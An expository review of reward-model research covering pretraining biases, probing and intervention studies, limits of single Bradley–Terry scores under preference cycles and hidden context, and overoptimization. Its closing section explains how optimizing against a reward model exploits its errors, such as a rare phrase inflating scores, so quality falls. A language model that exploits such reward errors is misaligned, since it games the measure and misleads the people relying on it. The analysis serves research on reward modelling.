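When the labels don't determine how a reward model should score an answer, something else must influence the score. Christian and colleagues traced part of that influence to pretraining. They studied ten leading open reward models, each built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to 54 questions. Half of the questions resembled "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked about the worst thing.

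They then used a word list that psychologists have validated to compare two groups of answers. Agency words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships. For the positive questions, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative questions, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations.

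Both groups of models had, on average, more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the difference was larger for the Gemma-based models. Those averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The pattern appears even when the training data is the same. One developer trained a Gemma-based and a Llama-based reward model on the same preference pairs, and the Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama give these words before any reward training, in both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. This fits the earlier evidence that reward models favor text to which the original language model gives high probability.

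They also treated the difference between the two language models as an implicit reward. The plain log ratio of the probabilities exaggerates differences between words that neither model would ever write. If a word's probability is one in a billion under the first model and one in a million under the second, the log ratio is 6.9, while a word that goes from 10% to 60% gets only 1.8. The researchers therefore weighted the ratio by the average probability:

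$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

where $p$ is the word's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. The rare word now scores about 0.000003 and the common one 0.63. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" came first and "Love" second from last, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models that they tested, and the gap generally grew with model size.

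To test whether preference training removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from small versions of Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs, the two models started far apart and then converged, as scores for agency words rose in the Gemma-based model and scores for communion words rose in the Llama-based one. They stopped converging about a third of the way through training, leaving a gap. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference. Models based on Qwen, an open family from Alibaba, still differed from both of the others after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained between two reward models that another team trained on more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's method deliberately preserves the original network's ability to write and may also preserve its biases.

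The comparison shows that two networks can learn from the same choices and generalize from them differently. It doesn't show that either family is wrong, because it includes no human ranking as a standard, and people disagree about whether freedom matters more than love. The partial convergence suggests that the models had too little data on this question, since preference pairs about emails and programs rarely bear on it. If so, adding more pairs of the usual kind may be inefficient, and a smaller set of comparisons between freedom and friendship might help more.

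### Probing for preferences

Researchers use probes to study what the network represents about an ordinary response, which scoring single words doesn't reveal. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced MRMBench, a benchmark that tests reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

They freeze the reward model and discard its score head. For each property, they train a new linear classifier on the vectors $h(x,y)$ of roughly 10,000 to 15,000 rated responses, then test it on about 1,000 more. In the Easy version, the classifier chooses between two labels, such as harmful and harmless. The Hard version adds a label in between. The table shows accuracy for two of the reward models.

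| Reward model and version | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, Easy | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, Hard | 87.3 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 68.6 | 59.6 | 63.0 |
| RM-Gemma-2B, Easy | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B, Hard | 45.5 | 71.7 | 27.2 | 21.5 | 38.2 | 62.1 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively but have difficulty capturing every dimension at once. The evidence is good for harmlessness in the larger model, where the probe remains accurate with three labels. Some of the other figures are less convincing. Five of the 16 networks in their main comparison score exactly 90.9% on the Easy version of complexity, which suggests that the probes mostly gave the most common label. RM-Gemma-2B's accuracy for coherence drops from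 72.5% to 21.5% with three labels, which is worse than guessing. A probe must be more accurate than always choosing the most common label to show that a network represents a property, and an average over six properties can hide cases where it isn't.

The results also do not show how much preference training adds. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B averages 79.6% on the Easy version, compared with 75.2% for a baseline that uses Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but the paper describes its baselines as trained on preference data too.

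The researchers also trained ten reward models from two Llama networks, using 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs, and used each to train the same language model with PPO. For every property, probe accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with how often the resulting model's answers beat the original's. That makes the probes useful for choosing a reward model. But more preference data could improve both the vectors and the score, so the correlation doesn't show that the score depends on the properties the probes detect.

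### Represented but not used

A probe and a score head apply different weights, $u$ and $w$, to the same vector. If making a response more truthful changes its vector by $\delta$, the probe can detect the change when $u \cdot \delta$ is large, but the score changes by $w \cdot \delta$, which may be zero. Detecting truthfulness with a probe therefore doesn't show that the reward model has learned to reward it.

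The same objection applies to Huo and colleagues' second method. They find the typical vectors for each property and measure how close a new response's vector is to them, taking closeness to mean that the score relies on that property. But the distance depends only on $h(x,y)$, so it would stay the same if the score head's weights were replaced with random ones. It therefore can't show what the score relies on. It may still show whether a response is familiar. Leaving distant responses out of PPO training raised the resulting model's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while leaving out the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

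*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests the general objection on a language model that judges statements true or false. The study compares the internal features that a probe relies on most with those that most affect the model's answer, then alters each group. Many of the features the probe used did not drive the answer. The final step is easier to check in a reward model, because a single linear head produces the score.

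The earlier steps are harder to analyze. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared two measures of how much each component matters in two open reward models. The first is the component's direct contribution to the score. A network with 32 layers adds 64 contributions into the final vector, and multiplying each by $w$ gives its exact share of the score. The second is how much the score changes when the component's output for the preferred response is replaced with its output for the rejected one. The two measures were not positively correlated, with average rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.03. In one comparison, a component in the last layer contributed 5.6 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect, while replacing the output of a component in the first layer changed the score by 30 points.

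This isn't entirely surprising, because a change in the first layer affects everything computed after it, and other components can compensate for a change near the end. The test used only three preference pairs per model, but the result is still a reason not to assume that a component's share of the score shows how much the score depends on it.

A direction's name can also be misleading. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts from one of the models and added each one to that model's vectors. Both "confidence" and "hedging" raised the score, by similar amounts. Since these concepts are nearly opposites, the two directions probably have something else in common.

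### Changing a feature and watching the score

The most direct way to test whether a score depends on a feature is to change only that feature. Xu, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, removed the problem statement from reasoning tasks and found that the scores hardly changed, while altering the numbers or breaking up the reasoning changed them considerably. The reward models evidently relied more on whether a solution was internally consistent than on whether it answered the question. However, a worked solution often repeats much of the problem, so removing the statement may remove less information than it seems to.

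Other researchers change the network's internal vectors. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a vector down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses. The two responses in each pair had the same content, but only one used Markdown formatting, such as headings and bold text. They then picked the ten features that responded most consistently to the formatting and set them to zero while the reward model scored new responses.

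They tested the edited models on RM-Bench, where style favors the correct response in Easy comparisons, the wrong one in Hard ones and neither in Normal ones. Across six Llama-based reward models, removing the features raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on Hard comparisons and lowered it by 5.1 points on Easy ones and only 1.0 on Normal ones. The scores had therefore depended on formatting, but the models kept most of their ability to judge content without the features. The table shows two of the six models. Its last row shows the results of removing the features found in the Skywork model from the Tulu model.

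| Reward model | Features removed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | None | 88.9% | 74.9% | 47.3% |
| Skywork | Its own | 83.9% | 74.1% | 56.5% |
| Tulu | None | 91.9% | 73.8% | 33.9% |
| Tulu | Its own | 86.4% | 73.6% | 44.2% |
| Tulu | Those found in Skywork | 54.2% | 63.4% | 62.3% |

Both reward models are built on the same Llama base and represent formatting in similar ways, but removing the same features had a much larger effect on Tulu. Sun and colleagues infer that the models share these features but rely on them to different degrees. The 10-point drop on Normal comparisons also suggests that the features help Tulu judge something besides formatting, such as clarity.

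*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) reports a similar test of one value, safety. Changing one feature associated with safety raised the scores of safety-related text and left other scores largely unchanged. But that reward model computes its score directly from such features, so the result is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models.

For separating wrong weighting from a lost distinction, the best experiments leave the representation alone and change only the score head. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, estimate a direction $C$ in which vectors change with a feature such as length or confidence, then reduce the head's weight in that direction:

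$$w' = w - \lambda\, \frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\, C.$$

In the earlier example of two medicines, weights of $(0.2, 1)$ on truth and length gave a short, true warning a score of 0.7 and a long, false answer a score of 2.0. With $C = (0, 1)$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the weights become $(0.2, 0.1)$. The true warning now scores 0.25 and the false answer 0.20, although neither answer's vector has changed.

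Across five reward models, edits of this kind raised average accuracy on the Hard part of RM-Bench from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a set of Chatbot Arena votes that conflict with style, they raised it from about 33% to 51%. The Chatbot Arena gain is larger, but it is weaker evidence that the models had information they weren't using. When style points to the wrong answer, a model that stops using style and has no other information will rise to 50% by guessing. The RM-Bench result is above 50%, so the vectors must have contained some information about correctness that style had outweighed in the original scores. Wrong weighting is therefore a better explanation than a lost distinction for the errors that the edits corrected. The remaining errors could have either cause.

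Removing a feature's direction from a reward model corrects little if the model doesn't rely on that feature. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes directions for length, position, uncertainty and confidence from several reward models. In an older model with a strong length bias, the length correction lowered the scores of longer responses more, as intended. Developers had trained the other models to avoid that bias.

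Correcting a reward model's reliance on one feature can also leave its reliance on others in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated features, so suppressing length may cause later training to reinforce flattery or a confident tone instead. If long answers also tend to be confident, a score corrected for length can still favor most of the same answers.

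Length can also be part of what people want. Someone who asks for a detailed travel plan wants more text than someone who asks for a train time. The same paper cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two methods that make scores less dependent on length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response. Researchers can examine the network to see how much its score depends on length, but to learn how much it should, they need to ask people to choose between answers that differ only in length.

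## Whether one score can represent many people's preferences

If researchers ask people to choose between a short travel plan and a long one, some will choose the short one and others the long one. A reward model that learns from all their choices gives each plan a single score. With two plans, the gap between the scores can predict whatever share of people chose the long one. With three or more plans, sometimes no set of scores can match the shares for every pair, even if the model represents every difference that people care about.

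### A cycle that no scores can match

Suppose a user asks for a wedding toast, and a language model writes a funny one (A), a sentimental one (B) and a very short one (C). A third of the workers rank them A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. None of these rankings is circular, but two-thirds of the workers prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the French philosopher who described it in the 1780s.

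Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two scores has to equal the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the share choosing one response divided by the share choosing the other. For a two-thirds majority, that is log 2, or 0.69. Going around the circle from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or 2.08. But the gaps between any three scores add up to zero:

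$$(r_A - r_B) + (r_B - r_C) + (r_C - r_A) = 0.$$

So no scores can match all three shares. The three comparisons are symmetrical, which makes equal scores the best compromise, and equal scores predict an even split every time. Compared with predicting the true shares, this adds a loss of

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\log\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log\frac{1/3}{1/2} \approx 0.057$$

nats per comparison. A nat is the unit of the Bradley–Terry loss when it uses natural logarithms. Accuracy suffers too. Ranking the toasts A, B, C matches 56% of individual choices, whereas a predictor that didn't have to use scores could match 67%. Neither more workers nor a larger network would help.

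A cycle can also stay hidden if workers never see one of the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training fits scores to bring the predicted shares as close as possible to the observed ones, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the dataset. If workers compare A with B and B with C, but never C with A, then scores of 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C fit the data perfectly. Those scores imply that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

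### What a richer representation changes

The toast example assumes that the network can tell all three toasts apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, also cover networks that can't. Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer one response to another, and let $\tilde p$ be the average of $p$ over all the pairs that look the same in the network's representation. The excess loss is the amount by which a reward model's loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every share. It splits exactly into two parts:

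$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big]}_{\text{discarded information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big]}_{\text{remaining misfit}},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the gap between the two scores.

The discarded information corresponds to a lost distinction. The remaining misfit includes conflict that no single score could express. In a real reward model it also includes errors from wrong weighting or too little data, because the formula holds for any scores, even poor ones. Only the smallest misfit that any scores could achieve is due to the limit of a single score. The formula also treats people's choices as correct, so it can't be used to detect a wrong target.

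Suppose the network gives the funny toast and the short toast the same vector. Against the sentimental toast, the funny one wins 67% of the time and the short one wins 33%, which averages to 50%. Every comparison now looks evenly split, so equal scores fit exactly, and the whole loss of 0.057 counts as discarded information. If the network learns to tell the two toasts apart, it discards nothing, but the scores can't fit the cycle, so the same 0.057 counts as misfit. The reward model's predictions are therefore no better, even though the representation has improved.

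Dong and colleagues' general result relies mainly on the assumption that a richer representation keeps every distinction a coarser one makes. Under that assumption, they prove that as the representation becomes richer, a lower bound on the discarded information either falls or stays the same, and a lower bound on the conflict either rises or stays the same. The bound on conflict depends on how often the log-odds around a cycle of three responses don't sum to zero, and by how much. Coarse representations can hide such cases by averaging over them. They don't prove that the conflict itself rises each time the representation becomes richer.

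A richer representation also need not make predictions worse. Under the same assumption, the score head can still give the scores it would have given without the new distinction, so the lowest achievable total loss can't rise. In practice a richer representation may still do worse, for example by fitting noise in a small dataset, but the cause is then too little data rather than a conflict between people.

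This makes the experiments harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues used three collections of human preferences: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of types of sushi), and MT-Bench (judgments of chatbot answers). They turned the items into vectors with two small sentence encoders, then varied how many dimensions they kept. As they kept more dimensions, they discarded less information but the misfit rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

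If the larger representations kept every distinction the smaller ones made, a rising total means that the fitted scores weren't the best available, perhaps because gradient descent stopped too early. In the DPO versions of the tests, the researchers kept the language model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within groups of similar items, so they didn't fit the rewards to each representation. The encoders are far smaller than the networks used in current reward models, and the preferences were about jokes and sushi rather than responses to a prompt. The experiments show that preferences can look more consistent in a coarse representation, but they are weak evidence that developers should use one.

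### Where cycles come from

The Jester and Sushi data also can't show that any individual has circular preferences, because the researchers derived each person's choices from that person's ratings or ranking, which rules out individual cycles. Any cycle in those datasets comes from combining different people's choices.

The two kinds of cycle have different remedies. In the toast example, each person's preferences fit a single score, and the reward model lacks only the user's group as an input. With that input, it could assign 2 to the user's favorite toast, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, and no conflict would remain. But if one person's own preferences form a cycle, as when someone compares one pair of restaurants by price, another by food and the third by distance, knowing who they are doesn't help. Researchers can tell the two kinds apart only if the dataset records who made each choice.

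Even one judge with perfectly orderly values can produce log-odds that don't add up. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models a worker's choice between two responses as

$$\text{log-odds} = \eta + \beta\,\big(R^*(y_1) - R^*(y_2)\big),$$

where $R^*$ is the value the worker would give a response after careful thought. The number $\beta$ reflects how much of the difference the worker notices, and $\eta$ is any habit that favors one response regardless of its value. Both can vary from pair to pair.

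Suppose three answers, A, B and C, have values of 2, 1 and 0, and A is so technical that workers struggle to compare it with the others. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. The majority picks the better answer in every pair. But the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0, and no set of scores can match them, because A's lead over C would have to equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so the reward model ranks B first, and more labels of the same kind would not correct this.

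In this case a single score could rank the answers correctly, and the error comes from how training turns choices into scores. So a nonzero sum doesn't prove that people's values conflict.

A sum of zero can also mislead, because it may result from how the dataset was built rather than from what people prefer. Pukdee and colleagues show that a single score fits the data exactly whenever the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. The score is the logarithm of the response's probability under the preferred source divided by its probability under the rejected source. Developers sometimes build pairs this way, using one language model for good responses and another for bad ones. The resulting dataset contains no cycles, regardless of which responses people would have chosen.

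### Hidden context and types of annotator

A reward model usually has no information about who made a choice or why. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024) call this missing information hidden context. According to Dong and colleagues' summary of that paper, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by the equivalent of the Borda count, which orders options by how often they beat the others on average. This ranking can differ sharply from one based on how much people benefit.

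Suppose a user asks for a brownie recipe, and the two responses differ only in whether they include walnuts. Nine people in ten value the walnut version 1 point more, and the tenth is allergic and values it 20 points less. If each person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, 66% of all choices favor walnuts, so the walnut recipe scores 0.65 higher. But if a point means the same to everyone, walnuts leave people 1.1 points worse off on average.

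Optimization makes this worse. In the ideal solution of RLHF with a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.65 multiplies the odds of the walnut recipe by almost 700. Nearly everyone would get walnuts, including people with allergies. Raheja and Pochhi cite research that found "preference collapse," the loss of minority preferences in RLHF, affects underrepresented groups most.

There is no cycle here, and the reward model has predicted the workers' pooled choices correctly, since its score gap matches them exactly. If the prompt mentioned the allergy, the same kind of reward model could learn to score the plain recipe higher for that user.

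Pairwise choices alone may not be enough to identify different types of workers. In one group of workers, half rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In another group, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. Both groups split evenly on every pair, so a dataset of anonymous single comparisons looks the same either way. Rankings of all three responses would distinguish the groups, because nobody in the divided group ranks B first.

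Raheja and Pochhi cite a general result of this kind by Qin and colleagues. If annotators differ, researchers can't identify the underlying distribution of preferences from pairwise choices alone, however many they collect. They need rankings of at least three responses. Several choices by the same annotator may serve the same purpose if the dataset records who made them, because together they amount to a partial ranking. In the divided group, for example, anyone who picks A over B will also pick B over C.

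### Consistent choices that follow a habit

A habit can distort the target without leaving any inconsistency in the choices. In Xing's model, suppose workers notice the same share $\beta$ of every difference in value, and each response $y$ also gets a fixed bonus $b(y)$ for looking familiar. The scores

$$r(y) = \beta R^*(y) + b(y)$$

then fit the choices exactly. Each response carries its bonus into every comparison, so the log-odds always add up to zero around a circle.

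Suppose a correct answer in plain text has a value of 2, and a wrong answer with tidy headings has a value of 1 plus a bonus of 1.5 for its format. With $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer scores 2.5 to the correct one's 2, so workers choose the wrong one 62% of the time. A reward model that learns these scores has learned the wrong target, so a perfect fit to a single score is no evidence that the score measures what people would want on reflection.

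As in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, people's values can't be identified from their choices alone. Xing proves that any proposed values can fit the data, given some set of habits.

An even split is ambiguous in the same way. The two responses may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that few workers notice. In both cases, Bradley–Terry training gives the two responses nearly equal scores. Labels are also less informative when the difference is subtle. The number of labels needed to find out which response is better grows with $1/\beta^2$, so if workers notice half as much of the difference, researchers need about four times as many labels.

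Recording how long workers take to choose might help tell these cases apart. Xing reanalyzed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

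Judging the tilt of a bar isn't much like judging an essay, though. A fast decision about an essay doesn't show that the worker saw everything that mattered, because a worker who overlooks a false statement may also choose quickly and confidently. Still, participants in the experiment differed widely in how well they detected the same gap. The most sensitive participant's choices responded about six times as strongly to it as the least sensitive participant's.

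### Preferences in the prompt and preferences left out

Two benchmarks from 2026 test whether reward models can serve people who want different things. One states the preference in the prompt, while the other leaves it out in its standard test, so reward models score low on them for different reasons.

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) had language models write four responses to each of 1,097 questions, in styles that vary in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a new prompt for each response, designed to make that response the most suitable of the four. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and the best response is formal and terse. Another asks for an explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers, and the best response is casual and long. Each prompt also has two paraphrases.

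The table shows four of the 24 reward models and language-model judges that the researchers tested. Best-of-4 accuracy is how often the model ranks the right response above the other three. Guessing would give 25%. Consistency is how often the model ranks all four responses in the same order for all three wordings of a prompt.

| Model | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
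| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a score-head reward model | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four responses | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four responses | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, used as a verifier | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |

The model with the highest pairwise accuracy is not the one with the highest best-of-4 accuracy, although the gap between the top two is tiny. The ranking judges' consistency is low partly because even swapping the two worst responses counts as a failure.

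A single score could get every RMGAP item right. The score $r(x,y)$ depends on both the prompt and the response, so it can be higher for the formal definition with one prompt and for the casual explanation with the other. The errors must therefore have another cause. Reward models may have learned to favor one style in general and give too little weight to the request in the prompt, or their training data may contain too few such requests. Some items may also be ambiguous, because language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people inspected only a random 20% of the items. In the Reasoning domain, even the best score-head model gets only 66% of pairs right. Zhou and Li suggest that proofs and code leave little room for style, which makes the right response harder to identify.

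*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses real users' questions from a dataset that also lists what each user wanted from an answer. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered those wishes and one that deliberately avoided them. Human annotators rated how well each response met the user's wishes on a scale from 1 to 5. The responses that covered the wishes averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 across the three domains, and those that avoided them averaged about 1.5.

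Gemini 3 Flash, used as a judge, was the most accurate model, scoring 72.4% on arts and entertainment, 75.9% on lifestyle, and 75.5% on society and culture. It may have had an advantage because it wrote the responses. Among score-head reward models, InternLM2-7B was the best on lifestyle (71.7%) and on society and culture (75.0%).

But the standard test gives the models only the question and the responses, with no information about the user. Two users could ask the same question and want different answers, and the model would have no way to distinguish them. The missing 24% therefore can't show that reward models have failed to learn how people's preferences vary. It is more surprising that the models do so much better than guessing, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between personal wishes and what most people like. The chosen responses were also somewhat better in general, with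 helpfulness ratings 0.4 to 0.7 points higher, so a model could do fairly well by picking the more helpful response.

Simply adding a user's history to the input doesn't solve the problem. Ma and colleagues report that raw profiles make standard reward models less accurate, because developers trained them only on prompts and responses. They also adapted several methods for training personalized reward models, and none exceeded 68% accuracy in any domain. However, the dataset has only one question per user, so methods that normally use several had little data to learn from.

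### Models that allow cycles

Other preference models don't need the log-odds to add up. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* introduced the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector instead of a score and computes the log-odds from the two responses' vectors. For the three toasts, the model could space the vectors evenly around a circle and make the log-odds proportional to the sine of the angle from one to the next. With the right scale, each toast beats the next by exactly two to one.

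Vectors of this kind have trouble with a fourth toast that everyone prefers. In two dimensions, no position on the circle beats all three of the others. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, therefore add an ordinary score to the vectors:

$$\text{log-odds} = r(y_1) - r(y_2) + v(y_1)^{\top} W\, v(y_2), \qquad W^{\top} = -W.$$

The condition on the matrix $W$ ensures that swapping the responses reverses the sign. The score can put the fourth toast far above the others, and the vectors can represent the cycle among them.

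The researchers trained both kinds of model and a plain Bradley–Terry model on the same public preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2. The table shows the overall scores. For each model that uses vectors, it lists the better of two versions.

| Starting network | Bradley–Terry | General Preference Model | Score plus vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

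The combined model scores 1.23 points higher than the best alternative on Gemma and 0.85 points higher on Llama. Sampling error on RewardBench 2 is about one point, so these are slight gains at best. They also provide little evidence about cycles in preferences, because RewardBench 2 mostly tests correctness, which isn't circular. The improvement may come from the model's extra flexibility.

The differences were larger when Huang and colleagues used the preference models to train a language model. With preference models built on Gemma, the language model trained using the combined model and a training schedule designed for it won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. The one trained using plain Bradley–Terry scores won 40.9%. GPT-4 Turbo rather than people judged the comparisons, so this doesn't show that people's circular preferences caused the difference.

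If preferences are circular, there may be no best response to train towards. Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning, which looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats more than half the time. For the toasts, that mixture is writing each one a third of the time. An assistant that always wrote the funny toast would lose two-thirds of comparisons to one that always wrote the short toast.

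Whether an even mixture is a good answer depends on what causes the cycle. If the cycle exists only because three groups of users disagree, the mixture gives each user their favorite toast only a third of the time. An assistant that asked whether they wanted a funny, sentimental or short toast could give everyone their favorite. Nash learning makes more sense when a single user's preferences are circular or when the assistant can't find out who the user is.

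Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a different change, called distributional preference learning, in which the model predicts a range of possible scores for each response. Developers can use a wide range as a sign that the choices depend on something missing from the model's input, such as an allergy, though it doesn't show which users want what.

### How much a single score loses

Developers can reasonably argue that a single score is good enough if preference cycles are rare or weak. Dong and colleagues cite a proof that, under general assumptions, a large pool of annotators will almost certainly produce at least one cycle. That proof alone doesn't settle the question, because one cycle among thousands of responses would hardly affect a reward model's accuracy.

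Xing measured the effect in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 64 language models. Xing left out ties and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group, which had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. If a single score for each model determined its chances of winning, the log-odds of each model beating the next would add up to zero around any cycle of models, apart from random noise. In the votes, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds could not come from any set of scores. Simulated votes without any real cycles averaged 2.5% from noise alone, and fewer than 1% of the simulations reached 4.2%.

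The votes don't quite fit a single score, but the loss is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after correcting for noise. The loss in the toast cycle is 0.082 bits, about 60 times the corrected figure. No individual cycle stood out. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence for any cycles became weaker.

These figures compare language models across many prompts, not individual responses. Suppose people prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A on questions about toasts, but have the opposite preferences on questions about recipes. Averaging over both would hide the cycles. The figures could also show a cycle that no group of people has, because different users judged different pairs of models on different prompts. The 74 pairs are only 15% of the 496 possible ones. To measure cycles among responses directly, researchers would need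 many people to compare the same three responses to the same prompt, and some of those people to do it twice.

The available evidence supports the developers' use of a single score to predict which of two responses most people will choose. The measured conflict between preferences is small, and adding vectors improves accuracy by only about one percentage point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept single scores for everyday decisions such as shopping, and much of what people ask chatbots involves similar decisions. Cycles in people's preferences are therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors of a reward model that gets 30% of human choices wrong.

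A score can fit people's choices well and still serve some of them badly. In the walnut example, a single score loses nothing by Xing's measure, yet it favors the recipe that harms one person in ten. To notice this, developers would need to know who made each choice and how much it mattered to them. Most developers discard even the workers' own ratings of how strongly they preferred a response.

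## What failure under optimization shows

Overoptimization, in which the score keeps rising while the responses get worse, can happen even with a reward model that ranks ordinary responses well. Some people see this as the best evidence that reward models lack something important. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Strong optimization against a reward model produces responses that score high and are bad.
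2. A reward model that had captured people's preferences would not give bad responses high scores.
3. So reward models lack some of the structure of people's preferences.

The first premise often holds. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), optimizing against a fixed reward model almost always raises its score, but true quality usually improves only at first and then often declines. The second premise is much weaker. It would hold for a reward model without errors, but a model trained on a limited number of choices always makes some, and searching for high scores tends to find them.

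### How selection finds errors

Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model's score equals the quality plus an independent random error with the same distribution. This reward model isn't missing any structure, because its score gives quality the right weight and the rest is noise. The correlation $\rho$ between score and quality is 0.71, so the share of pairs it ranks correctly is

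$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} = 75\%.$$

If the reward model picks the best of 16 responses, the winner's average score is about 2.5, but its average true quality is only 1.25. If it picks the best of 1,024, the average score is about 4.6 and the true quality 2.3, so the reward model overrates the winner by 2.3 points instead of 1.25. The highest-scoring response usually wins partly because it is good and partly because it has a large error in its favor, and both its quality and its error increase on average when the reward model has more responses to choose from.

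Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula. For independent normal quality $X$ and error $Z$, both with mean zero, the expected quality of a response with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; s.$$

In the example both variances are 1, so quality is on average half the score at any score. If better training data cut the error variance to 0.25, pairwise accuracy would rise to 85%. The highest-scoring of 1,024 responses would have a quality of 2.9, and its score would overstate that quality by only 0.7. The overestimate would still grow with the number of responses, but more slowly.

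Any reward model with random errors has a growing gap between score and quality, so the gap is no evidence of missing structure. In this example, users still benefit from every increase in N.

### When true quality falls

Quality never falls in the example above. Gao and colleagues point out that if independent normal noise were the only problem, quality would keep rising with the score, so a fall must have another cause.

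A rare but large error is enough to make a reward model fail under optimization. Suppose a reward model scores every response exactly right, except that one response in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 20 points to its score but is unrelated to quality. This reward model ranks 99.9% of pairs correctly, because few pairs contain the phrase and it reverses the ranking in only half of those. With best-of-150, the average quality of the winner is about 2.3, since most sets of 150 responses don't contain the phrase. With best-of-3,000, nearly every set contains it, and the average quality falls to about 0.9.

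Optimizing against a reward model with 75% accuracy can keep improving the results indefinitely, while optimizing against one with 99.9% accuracy can make them worse. The effect is milder in real reward models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the language model trained with it, and concluded that accuracy alone may not reflect overoptimization.

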